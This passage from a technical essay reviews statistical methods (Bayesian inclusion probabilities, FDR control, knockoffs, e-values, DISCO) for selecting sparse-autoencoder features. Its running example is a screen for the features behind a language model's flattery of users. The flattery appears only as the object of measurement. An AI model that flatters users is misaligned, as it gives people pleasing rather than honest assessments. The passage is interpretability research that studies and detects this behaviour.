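The scores also help estimate b₁. If features with praise labels keep showing strong evidence, the remaining praise features become more plausible. But a coefficient learned this way reflects both how plausible features are and how much power the screen has to detect them. Suppose that 1 per cent of rare features and 1 per cent of common ones matter, with equal effects per activation. The screen detects the common ones and almost none of the rare ones, so the fitted coefficient understates the plausibility of rare features,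 and the prior then makes them even harder to find. Rognon-Vael, Rossell and Zwiernik (2025), in *Improving variable selection properties with data integration and transfer learning*, prove a version of this for groups of variables. In large samples, their estimate of a group's share of relevant variables is too low by at least the share whose effects are too small to detect. It may be safer to leave out firing frequency as a covariate, or to let the expected effect size depend on it as well.

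### Synchronous neurons

Scott, Kelly and colleagues (2013) faced a similar problem in neuroscience. In *False discovery rate regression*, they analysed recordings of 128 single neurons or small groups of neurons in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque shown moving gratings. They wanted to know which of the 8,128 pairs fired within milliseconds of each other more often than expected by chance. Each pair had a z-value for synchrony and two covariates: the distance between the neurons, and the correlation between their tuning curves, which record how strongly a neuron responds to each orientation of the grating.

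Their method treats each z-value as a draw from one of two distributions, f₁ for synchronous pairs and f₀ for the rest. Pair i is synchronous with prior probability cᵢ, which follows the logistic formula above, with smooth curves for the two covariates. The posterior probability is then

cᵢf₁(zᵢ) / [cᵢf₁(zᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ)f₀(zᵢ)]

Scott and colleagues first estimated f₀ from the data, because the z-values fitted the standard normal distribution poorly. They then estimated f₁ without the covariates. Finally, they alternated between computing every pair's posterior probability and refitting the logistic formula to those probabilities, until the results converged.

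The method flagged 763 pairs at a Bayesian FDR of 10 per cent, meaning that 1 minus the posterior probability averages 0.10 over the list. The same analysis without covariates flagged 489. Most of the additional pairs had borderline z-values and lay close together. With typical tuning correlation, a pair 1,200 micrometres apart had a prior probability of 16.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for a pair 2,433 micrometres apart. If the z-value is 20 times as likely under f₁ as under f₀, the posterior probability is 0.80 for the close pair and 0.32 for the distant one.

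Nobody knows which pairs were synchronous, so the 274 extra findings are not evidence of accuracy, and Scott and colleagues call them tentative. Their simulations are more informative. In one setting with strong signals and useful covariates, the method found 30 per cent of the real signals, while Benjamini–Hochberg found 22 per cent. On average, less than 10 per cent of each method's findings were false. When the covariates were useless, that average rose only to about 11 per cent for the method and stayed close to 10 per cent for a fully Bayesian version.

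Lin and Tokdar (2026), in *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates*, reanalysed a public version of the data with 7,004 pairs. They let the covariates change f₁ as well as the prior probability, and flagged 1,112 pairs, compared with 721 for the earlier method. The extra pairs again lay mostly at short distances and had moderate z-values, and Lin and Tokdar accept that they cannot tell from the data whether these pairs are real. Letting f₁ vary is still clearly useful in a flattery screen, where features for praise should mostly have positive coefficients and features for harsh criticism negative ones. If all features share one f₁, a praise label makes a negative coefficient as credible as a positive one.

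Both analyses use one z-value per hypothesis. In a one-at-a-time feature screen, they would still report features like B in the early example, which predicts the score only through its correlation with A. To answer the conditional question, the researcher has to put pⱼ into the prior over candidate models.

### Groups with their own rates

A simpler version divides the features into groups, such as layers or frequency bands, and treats them as exchangeable only within each group. If each group g has m_g features, of which a candidate model includes k_g, and each has its own unknown inclusion probability, the prior is a product of beta-binomial terms:

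P(M) = ∏_g 1/[(m_g + 1)·C(m_g, k_g)]

As an invented example, suppose 200 features in the earlier screen with 4,096 prompts have labels connected with praise, agreement or approval. Of these, 10 really predict flattery, and so do about 3 of the other 32,568 features. The table compares using one shared inclusion rate with using a separate rate for each group, with every rate set to its true value.

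| | Shared rate, all 32,768 | Plausible group of 200 | Remaining 32,568 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability | 0.04% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Standard errors needed | 4.89 | 3.77 | 5.17 |
| Noise features expected to pass | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Chance of finding a real effect of 4.5 standard errors | 35% | 77% | 25% |

If all the real effects have that size, the analysis finds on average 4.6 of them under the shared rate and 8.5 under the separate rates, with almost no increase in false findings. The gain comes from the group of 200, and real features outside it become harder to find. If the labels were uninformative and the group contained only a proportional share of the relevant features, the analysis would find only 3.4 under the separate rates.

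The researcher does not need to know the rates if the group and the remaining features have separate beta-binomial(1,1) priors. The first feature in the group then needs 4.35 standard errors, and the first outside it needs 5.39. Once nine features from the group are in the model, the prior odds against a tenth are 19.1 to 1 (191/10), close to the 19 to 1 implied by a 5 per cent rate. Rognon-Vael and colleagues study the large-sample gain from a related method that uses a separate penalty for each group. In one of their examples, there are n² irrelevant variables, of which only √n belong to the small group. The method can then recover effects in that group half the size of the smallest that a common penalty can recover. They also show that uninformative groups do little harm in large samples.

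However, each additional group weakens the correction. In a screen of pure noise, a single beta-binomial(1,1) prior over all the features gives 0.002 false findings on average. Two groups give 0.005, and a hundred equal groups give about 0.27. If every feature were its own group, each would have even prior odds, and there would be 128 false findings, as in the uncorrected analysis. A researcher with many groups should therefore link their rates, for example by drawing the group coefficients in the logistic formula from a common distribution centred on zero.

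Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, shows that pooled and separate analyses can both go wrong. One example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 locations. A pooled analysis at a 10 per cent FDR flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses flagged 281 in the front half and none in the back, so pooling had hidden findings in the front and created the nine in the back.

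A group of fewer than a few hundred cases is too small for a fully separate analysis, in Efron's judgement. Efron offers a formula that adjusts the pooled result instead:

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × (group A's share of null cases at z)/(group A's share of all cases at z)

where fdr(z) is the probability that a case with that z-value is null. Suppose the 200 plausible features make up 0.6 per cent of the null features at every z-value, but 6 per cent of all the features with z-values near 4. A pooled probability of 0.5 that such a feature is noise then becomes 0.05 for a member of the group.

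This shortcut assumes that noise has the same distribution in every group, and in Efron's data it did not. In one band of 1,956 locations, all the z-values were shifted upwards, possibly because of the scanner. Many of the pooled findings came from this band, but none remained when Efron compared its locations with one another. An SAE screen could have the same problem if flattering responses were longer and most features in one layer responded slightly to length. A high inclusion rate for that layer would then lead the screen to report features as discoveries because of their shared response to length.

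### Priors written by a language model

Sorting 32,768 labels by hand is tedious, and a language model can do it quickly. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, ask a language model to rate each variable's importance from 1 to 5, and convert the ratings into inclusion probabilities:

pⱼ = s × rⱼ^η / (average of r^η over all features)

Here rⱼ is the rating, s is the overall inclusion rate and η controls how strongly the ratings affect the inclusion probabilities. Suppose the 200 plausible features get a 5, the rest get a 1, and s is the shared rate of 0.04 per cent. With η = 1, the inclusion probability is 0.2 per cent for each plausible feature and 0.04 per cent for each of the others. With η = 3.9, these become about 5 and 0.01 per cent, as in the table. With η = 0, the ratings have no effect. Skinner and colleagues give η = 0 a prior probability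 of one half, so the ratings can drop out of the analysis if they conflict with the data.

They tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which 20 mattered. Good ratings greatly improved selection, while random ratings barely changed it. An earlier method that builds ratings into the lasso did much worse with mediocre ratings, with errors up to 1.64 times those of the ordinary lasso. Adding the ratings to a spike-and-slab analysis reduced its error in predicting kidney injury by an average of 5 per cent across five groups of heart-surgery patients. Asking the language model directly for inclusion probabilities increased the error in all five groups. Language models seem better at ranking variables than at judging how many matter.

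Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give reasons for caution. They asked two language models to guess regression coefficients, which is harder than rating importance, and tested the guesses on 18 further problems. The guesses helped on six and hurt on four. Errors in repeated answers were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, so an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Skinner and colleagues suggest averaging several sets of ratings to stabilise them, which would reduce random variation but probably not these shared errors.

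Much of the error came from the language models' tendency to report marginal effects when the regression needed conditional ones. In a flattery screen, a language model would probably give high ratings to every feature that sounds like praise, including those that add nothing once the others are in the regression. These ratings still help separate praise features from Arabic-text features, but they are a poor guide to which of ten praise features belongs in the regression.

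### Using the same data twice

As with blocks of split features, the researcher must choose groups and ratings without looking at the scores that will later test them. Suppose a researcher instead runs the screen first and then names the 200 highest-ranked features as the plausible group, with a 5 per cent inclusion rate. If all the scores were pure noise, an average of about 5.4 of the 32,768 features would lie more than 3.77 standard errors from zero. All of them would land in the group and pass, whereas a group of 200 chosen in advance would produce an average of about 0.03 false positives.

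Few people would do this openly, but a milder version is easy to make by mistake. The researcher reads the labels of the top 1,000 features and keeps the 200 that seem related to flattery. If one noise feature in five has a label that seems to fit, this produces about one false finding on average, which is still about 30 times too many. A rate of one in five is easy to reach, since exclamation marks, apologies and the word "you" can all seem relevant to flattery after the fact.

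Labels can also leak the scores unintentionally. If a person or a language model writes them from the screened responses, they may describe the flattery, so the labels should come from unrelated text. A language model might also have been trained on published findings about the same dictionary. To rule this out, Skinner and colleagues used unpublished patient records, and Zou and Liu used housing data from after the language models' training cut-off for one of their data sets.

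A fully Bayesian analysis can learn the coefficients of the logistic formula from the scores without counting any score twice, provided the researcher fixes the covariates and the prior on their coefficients beforehand. Empirical Bayes does count the scores twice, but this does little harm when thousands of features determine a handful of coefficients, as the 11 per cent false share in the simulations suggests. Lin and Tokdar avoid the double counting by dividing the hypotheses into two halves and judging each half with a rule fitted to the other. For SAE features, near-copies would have to stay in the same half, because otherwise a feature would be judged with a rule fitted partly to its near-copy's score.

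The simplest safeguard is to write down the groups, the covariates and any instructions to a language model before computing any behaviour scores. A researcher who needs to see some scores first can use part of the prompts to choose the groups and compute the PIPs from the rest. An even split would leave 2,048 prompts for the test, and a feature in the plausible group would then need an effect worth 5.2 standard errors in the full data, which is more than the 4.89 it needs without groups. Using a fifth of the prompts to choose the groups lowers the requirement to about 4.2. Prompts written from the same template must stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a chance pattern in one template could affect both the choice of groups and the test. If an earlier flattery study used different prompts, the researcher can choose the groups from its results and keep all 4,096 new prompts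 for the test.

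## Error-rate methods already tried on SAE features

Researchers have tried several frequentist methods on SAE features, none of which gives a feature a prior probability.

The simplest method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a target false discovery rate (FDR) of q, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/m, and reports the features with the r smallest p-values. Guo and colleagues used it to choose features in four pairs of network and SAE, one task at a time. It selected 39 features for the task that includes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak".

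The procedure keeps the FDR at or below q if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Under arbitrary dependence among m tests, this bound grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 features. To guarantee an FDR of at most 10 per cent under any dependence, a researcher would have to run the procedure with q set to 0.9 per cent.

A flattery screen usually falls between these cases, because its estimates are correlated and its tests are two-sided (a feature may promote flattery or suppress it). *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro in about 90 minutes, in which the procedure exceeds its target false discovery rate (FDR) for such tests even though the estimates are normally distributed. Most statisticians had believed for about twenty years that this could not happen. In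 the counterexample, 96 per cent of the hypotheses are null, and one shared factor pushes the null and non-null estimates in opposite directions. At a target of 1 per cent, the FDR exceeds 1.04 per cent.

That excess is too small to matter in practice. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) shows that the ratio of actual to target FDR can grow without limit as the target q shrinks, but *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that the actual FDR is at most of order q·log(1/q), however many tests there are. Correlation alone is therefore a modest problem for this procedure, and a smaller one than non-normal estimates, which a feature active on four prompts may well produce.

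### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar's sentiment study used a version of the method called model-X knockoffs, which gives every feature a decoy, an artificial column of numbers. The decoys must correlate with one another and with the other features just as the originals do, and must carry no extra information about the label.

Enkhbayar fitted one logistic regression to the 512 features and their 512 decoys, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each feature's score W is the absolute size of its own coefficient minus that of its decoy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of features with W below −t estimates the number of false ones above t. The method therefore picks the smallest threshold t for which

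(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. 332 features had a positive W, so at most 180 had a negative one. If all 180 were irrelevant, about 180 of the positive ones probably were too, which leaves about 150 with some signal. A list of 129 is therefore plausible if the decoys are fair.

It is doubtful that the guarantee holds here. It requires that swapping a feature with its decoy leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the activations. The third-ranked feature was active on only 5 per cent of sentences, so its column is mostly exact zeros, while its decoy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Matching the covariances may be enough for common features, whose coefficients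 depend on averages over thousands of sentences, but it is least convincing for rare features, whose coefficients depend on a few large activations. A good check would be to attach artificial labels to the real activations and count the false selections, but Enkhbayar did not report doing this.

Near-duplicate features cause a separate problem. The construction uses a single number s to set how much each decoy differs from its feature, and s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If the features have unit variance and two of them have a correlation of 0.99, s is at most 0.02. Every decoy then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own feature, so even strong features are hard to distinguish from their decoys.

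Enkhbayar cut the dictionary to 512 features because the method needs more sentences than features to estimate the covariances reliably. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict the label when the other features are known, but here the test accounts for only the 511 others that were kept. A feature that predicts the label only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 discarded features therefore counts as a true discovery.

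### Are the selected features genuine computation?

The study does not support Enkhbayar's description of the 129 features as genuine computational patterns and the rest as noise or spurious correlations. Its labels are the sentiment ratings that come with the film reviews, and the analysis does not use Pythia-70M's output. The result shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but so did the activations of a BERT with random weights. Enkhbayar concedes in the limitations section that the association need not be causal, and Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of an intervention.

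A feature's failure to pass a threshold is not evidence that it is irrelevant. Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative W as actively misleading, although irrelevant features should have a negative W about half the time.

The paper's supporting figures are also weak. It reports that the selected features had 5.4 times the average score of the rest, but the selection used that same score. Even with pure normal noise, comparing the top quarter with the rest would give a ratio of about 2. The reported accuracy of 77.4 per cent was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier.

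The paper also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR is an average, so the share of false positives in any one list can exceed 10%. Enkhbayar also used only one random seed to generate the decoys, and a different seed could have produced a different list.

Knockoffs are also limited when a behaviour has few relevant features. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule reports either nothing or at least 1/q features, which is 10 at a 10 per cent target and 20 at 5 per cent. If flattery depended on nine features and all nine easily beat their decoys, the rule would still report nothing at 10 per cent unless it also selected an irrelevant feature.

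### E-values from ablations

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null is true, like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet against the null. The chance of an e-value of 20 or more under a true null is therefore at most 1 in 20.

The researcher can bet the winnings again on the next batch of prompts, which multiplies the e-values. The running product is an e-process, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the results after every batch and stop at any time. This isn't valid with an ordinary p-value, because someone who keeps testing at the 0.05 level will eventually get a significant result from noise.

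This freedom makes confidence intervals wider. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals for the average effect of interventions on a network, scored between 0 and 1. After 1,000 runs, the simple 95 per cent interval has a margin of 0.043 if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance, and 0.095 if it must stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. Asiaee's better version, which adapts to the variance of the scores, needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to certify a claim.

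The e-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. With K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk), and reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. This keeps the FDR at or below α under any dependence between the e-values.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, by Khera, applies e-BH to SAE features of GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification. In this task, the network must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Khera built an e-process for each feature by comparing runs with and without an ablation, so the null hypothesis concerns the effect of an intervention rather than a correlation. At a target false discovery rate of 5 per cent, six of 89 candidates passed, so each had an e-value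 of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. The method made no false discoveries in ten runs on artificial data with known answers.

Knockoffs with a normal distribution found none of the 89. This may be only weak evidence against the normal approximation, because the standard knockoff rule at 5 per cent reports either no features or at least 20. If Khera used that rule, six real features would have been too few to be reported on their own. The two methods also test different hypotheses, since knockoffs test only for association.

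The guarantee for the six features covers only the 89 candidates, and it would fail if someone had chosen those candidates for their large ablation effects on the same prompts. Khera notes that five of the six features have published descriptions that fit the task. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a description can easily seem to fit after the fact.

### Allowing a few false findings

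Carlson used SAE features to measure texts written by people rather than to study the network. In one experiment, respondents read an explanation that blamed inflation on pent-up demand, and a day later explained inflation in their own words. Carlson recorded whether each of 5,420 features was active in each of 758 answers and tested whether reading the explanation had changed how often each feature appeared.

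Romano and Wolf's method limits the probability of k or more false rejections, which is the familywise error rate when k = 1. To set the threshold, the researcher repeatedly multiplies each answer's deviation from the average by a random normal number and recomputes all 5,420 test statistics. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the k-th largest statistic across repetitions. All the features of one answer share the same random number, so the procedure preserves the correlations between features without modeling them. If at least k features pass, the procedure lowers the threshold and tests the others again.

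| Experiment | Answers | Bonferroni | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about pent-up demand | 758 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

Accounting for the correlations gained little over Bonferroni, but allowing up to four false findings gained a lot. Whether four is acceptable depends on the number of discoveries, since four would be 2.5 per cent of the 162 discoveries but 24 per cent of the 17.

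Carlson also shows how to turn this into a limit on the proportion of the list that is false. In the first experiment, a researcher could add the 13 next-strongest features and still have 95 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of the resulting 175 are false. This is a stronger guarantee than an FDR of 10 per cent. No such guarantee is possible in the second experiment.

The theory behind these figures requires large samples and a small k. For m features and n texts, the error in the threshold vanishes only if k⁸(log mn)⁵/n approaches zero, but this quantity is above 400 million for k = 5 in the second experiment. The theory alone therefore does not guarantee error control at this sample size. Carlson relies on simulations based on real SAE data, in which the method's error rate stayed within its limit in all but the smallest samples. Carlson also recommends placebo tests, in which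 the researcher assigns the treatment labels at random, so that every discovery is false, and raises k until the procedure makes too many false discoveries.

These methods test each feature marginally, one at a time. That suits a randomised experiment meant to find what the reading changed. In a flattery screen, they would report features like B in the early example, which is linked to the score only through a correlated feature.

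### DISCO and hypotheses about behaviour

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISCO, a Google DeepMind method that uses e-values to screen a network's behaviours rather than its internal features. Language models propose hypotheses about the network, such as that it writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. The researchers then retested each reported behaviour with 100 new queries.

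Madras and colleagues first find that searches without any statistical test are very unreliable. They tried five, from asking the network about itself to an investigating agent that keeps a research log, and the FDRs averaged over the tasks ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. Adding e-BH brought the FDRs down to around the target of 0.1, but cut true discoveries by 36 per cent on average. In a task about left- and right-handed people in generated images, self-reports filtered by e-BH still missed the target, with an estimated FDR of 0.29. The researchers suspect that some of the proposed hypotheses were not properly testable.

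Part of the lost power comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If a researcher allows for 100 and tests only 20, every e-value has to be five times as large as necessary. DISCO uses the number actually tested. It works in rounds:

- A language model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an old one.
- The target network answers a batch of queries, and a test turns the answers into a p-value.
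- The p-value p becomes an e-value κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand, and multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
- DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its total reaches a set limit (50 in the main experiments) or after a set number of rounds (three).

When the queries run out, e-BH selects from the totals. The number of hypotheses depends on the data, which would normally invalidate e-BH. DISCO prevents this by giving the proposing model only the broad range in which each total lies, never the target's answers. The proof also assumes that the distribution of p-values under the null is known and that the target has no memory of earlier queries.

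At the 10 per cent target, DISCO averaged 7.1 verified discoveries on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar method that fixes the maximum number of hypotheses beforehand averaged 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated FDR was 1 per cent or less for both methods.

This improvement would do little for an SAE screen, because the researcher knows the size of the dictionary from the start. It could help someone who keeps training probes for new concepts during the search and doesn't know in advance how many there will be. Researchers could also use DISCO to confirm that a network flatters people under certain conditions before they screen for the features responsible.

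### The earlier screen under other rules

The next table compares the rules on the invented data from the earlier screen of 32,768 features, in which eleven features stood out.

| Rule, at a 5% target | Features reported | Weakest feature reported (standard errors from zero) |
|---|---|---|
| e-BH, with Bayes factors as e-values | 7 | 5.6 |
| Average of 1 − PIP, beta-binomial(1,1) | 8 | 5.3 |
| Bonferroni | 10 | 4.9 |
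| Benjamini–Hochberg, corrected for any dependence | 10 | 4.9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11 | 4.5 |

Knockoffs would almost certainly report nothing, since they need 20 features at this level.

The first row is possible because a Bayes factor against a fully specified null is an e-value. It is a ratio of two probabilities of the data, and its average under the null is exactly 1, whatever coefficient prior the researcher chose. A bad coefficient prior therefore makes e-BH less powerful but does not break its guarantee. (The noise level is known in this example. If it were unknown, the null would not be fully specified and the researcher would need a more careful construction.)

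This suggests adding a step to the Bayesian screen that takes little computation and that none of the SAE studies above has tried. The researcher could run e-BH on the one-feature Bayes factors and mark the features that pass. Here, seven of the nine features with a PIP above one half would pass. The evidence for those seven concerns only their marginal link to the score, but it does not depend on the model prior or on how the features are correlated. Selecting the other two relies on the prior.

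### What each approach guarantees

| Method | What it limits or reports | Main assumption | Correlated features | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Average false share | Valid p-values | Full guarantee only under independence or positive dependence | No |
| Knockoffs | Average false share | Known joint distribution of the features | Guarantee holds, but near-copies reduce power | No |
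| e-BH on e-processes | Average false share | Valid e-values | Guarantee holds | Yes |
| Romano–Wolf | Probability of k or more false findings | Large sample, small k | Procedure estimates the correlations | No |
| Beta-binomial PIPs | Probability for each feature | Correct priors and regression | Near-copies split the probability | Yes, if the priors are right |

The frequentist guarantees hold regardless of which features matter or how many do. The Bayesian probabilities are right on average only if the priors describe the pool the features come from. But every method in the table can fail if the researcher treats prompts written from the same template as independent.

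The researcher's reason for stopping does not change the posterior, which depends only on the data. If the priors are right, nine in ten features with a PIP of 0.9 matter, even if the researcher stopped as soon as the list looked good. The frequentist error rate does depend on the stopping rule. In a dictionary of pure noise, an average of 0.002 features pass the threshold for a first feature, a Bayes factor of 32,768, at a fixed 4,096 prompts. If the researcher checks after every prompt and never stops collecting, the bound for e-processes guarantees only that the average number that ever pass is at most about one. Someone who plans to monitor a screen and wants a frequentist guarantee should use e-BH, which requires a Bayes factor of 655,360 for a lone feature at a 5 per cent target.

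The clearest advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it can use prior information, though e-BH can use some too. A researcher can multiply each e-value by a weight, as long as the weights are fixed beforehand and average 1. Giving half the total weight to the 200 features with plausible labels would multiply their e-values by about 82 and halve those of the rest. A plausible feature would then need an e-value of 8,000 to be selected alone. Poorly chosen weights would reduce power but preserve the FDR guarantee, whereas a poorly chosen prior makes the PIPs wrong. But the Bayesian analysis can estimate from the scores how common relevant features are in each group.

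The approaches differ most in what a reader can learn from them about a single feature. Enkhbayar's strongest feature had a score of 1.55 and the weakest selected ones about 0.16, but the FDR guarantee is the same for both. They belong to a list in which, on average, at most 10 per cent of the features are false. Carlson's partial remedy is to run the procedure for k = 1, 5 and 10 and report the smallest k at which each feature passes. This grades the features but does not give the probability that each one is real.

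An e-value is specific to a feature, but it is not the probability that the feature is real. If an e-value of 297 were a Bayes factor, the feature would have a 77 per cent probability of being real at prior odds of 1 to 88, but less than 1 per cent at prior odds of 1 to 32,768. Choosing between these probabilities requires a prior. The posterior inclusion probability (PIP) gives the probability that a feature is real, but the reader has to accept the prior used to compute it.

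### Why inclusion frequencies are not probabilities

Some methods give each component a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a PIP. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computes one for each connection in an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. These graphs are too large to read, so analysts remove the weaker nodes and connections, and the result depends on the cut-offs they choose. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several combinations of cut-offs and records how often each connection survives, as a share of the combinations. In an analysis with three combinations, 2.5 per cent of the connections survived all three, while 73 per cent survived in fewer than half.

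Parekh compares this share to a PIP but states that it has no FDR guarantee and is not a posterior over pruning strategies. CIRCUS adapts stability selection, which repeats an analysis on random subsets of the data and has error bounds under certain conditions. Those bounds do not apply to CIRCUS because it varies the settings instead of the data.

Suppose a connection survives six of nine combinations, a share of 0.67. If the analyst adds nine stricter combinations and the connection survives none of them, its share falls to 0.33, and CIRCUS reclassifies it from a possible alternative pathway to noise, even though there is no new evidence about the network. A PIP also depends on the analyst's choices, through the prior, but it weights each candidate model by how well that model predicted the data, whereas CIRCUS weights all combinations equally.

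The share does not correct for multiplicity either. A connection that looks strong only because of an error in the graph will still look strong at every cut-off, and so get a share of 1. Parekh found that connections that survived all 25 combinations had an average influence about 70 times that of connections that survived only one, but this is almost guaranteed because the pruning removes connections with little influence. The rank correlation between a connection's share and the approximate effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

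The share measures how much a finding depends on the analyst's settings. A Bayesian screen could use the same check, for example by recomputing the PIPs under ten combinations of model prior and coefficient prior. A feature whose PIP exceeded one half in nine of them would be fairly robust to those choices, but the probability that it predicts flattery could still be 0.6 or 0.99.

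## From a selected feature to an explanation of behaviour

A feature that keeps a high PIP under every reasonable prior almost certainly has a nonzero coefficient in the regression. But the coefficient can be too small to matter, and even a large one does not show that the network uses the feature to produce flattery.

### Effects too small to matter

With 4,096 prompts and 32,768 features, the first feature needed a correlation of 0.084 with the flattery score to be selected. With a million prompts, the threshold rises from 5.4 to 5.9 standard errors, but the standard error shrinks so much that a correlation of about 0.006 is enough. Such a feature accounts for less than 0.004 per cent of the variation in flattery. Because prompts are easy to obtain and few coefficients are exactly zero, a screen with enough prompts would select most of the dictionary.

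Bayes factors are less prone than p-values to favouring tiny effects in large samples. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that the Bayes factor for a given p-value shifts towards the null as the sample grows. But the penalty for an extra feature grows only with √n, while the evidence for any true effect grows exponentially with n, so a tiny effect will still be selected once the sample is large enough.

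The remedy is to set a minimum effect size and test whether the coefficient exceeds it. An interval-null Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the coefficient lies within a small range around zero, called a region of practical equivalence, with the hypothesis that it lies outside. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) recommends choosing this range before seeing the data. The data can also be too weak to favour either hypothesis clearly. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) reanalyses a small trial of calcium and blood pressure, treating standardised effects below 0.1 as negligible. The Bayes factors in favour of a larger effect were all between 1 and 1.4.

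The next table applies a minimum of 0.1 to the flattery screen. Coefficients are in noise standard deviations per standard deviation of activation, and each feature is treated as the only candidate under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior.

| Prompts | Estimated coefficient | Probability that it is not zero | Probability that it exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | above 0.999 | 0.74 |
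| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The researcher can also build the minimum effect size into a spike-and-slab prior by giving the spike a fixed width. Small effects then stay unselected, which is the aim here, although Narisetty and He treated it as a flaw. With prior odds of 32,768 to 1 against a feature and a slab one noise standard deviation wide, a spike with a standard deviation of 0.019 excludes coefficients below about 0.1 at any sample size.

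For rare features, the minimum should apply per activation, as the limit on the slab does. A feature that is on for four of 4,096 prompts has to raise the score by 3.2 noise standard deviations each time to have a coefficient of 0.1.

### What activation data leave open

Suppose two entries in a network's activations are equal on every natural prompt, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first entry gives a slope of one, but steering the first entry does not change the output. If the output instead depended only on the first entry, steering it would have its full effect, but every natural prompt would produce the same data as before, so no statistic computed from those data can distinguish the two networks.

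Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this in an October 2026 study. Natural prompts move the activations in some directions and leave others unexplored. Guo and colleagues add a linear function to the network's true response that is zero at every observed activation but slopes along an unexplored direction. The altered response fits the data equally well but gives a different effect for any intervention whose average edit has a component in that direction. If the average edit lies even partly outside the explored directions, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. More prompts would leave fewer directions unexplored, but a finite set of observations still would not determine the slope of a curved response.

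A researcher with access to the weights can compute the missing slopes. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

attribution = average over prompts of (edit × gradient of the output)

where the edit is the change that the intervention makes to the activations, and the product is summed over their entries. This is a linear approximation to the intervention effect. It takes one backward pass per prompt, the same computation that training uses to find gradients.

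They compared attributions with linear probes on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with an SAE. The tasks ranged from naming a country's language to subtracting two-digit numbers. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

The probe did worse than random guessing, which would get half of the directions right, because it used only the activation at the last token. Many of the features were never active there, and for these the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a failure. This problem almost disappeared with probes that averaged over all tokens, but the predicted direction still disagreed with the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases. The probes were therefore more unreliable than systematically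 backwards. They also overstated the effects, since the attribution of steering for the selected features was typically only 3 to 5 per cent as large as the probe's coefficient.

The choice of features suffers too. Guo and colleagues used several rules to select up to ten features each per task, then ablated each rule's features together on new prompts. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects than features chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of network and task. Attribution also did better in 23 of the 28 against a method that, like Bayesian variable selection, allows for correlations between features, but this advantage is less certain because the interval for the average difference included zero. The comparison included no Bayesian rule, so it is unclear how well selection by PIP would have done.

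In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected features raised this probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, using a rule that required a contrast favouring attribution, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

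### Features that respond to wording

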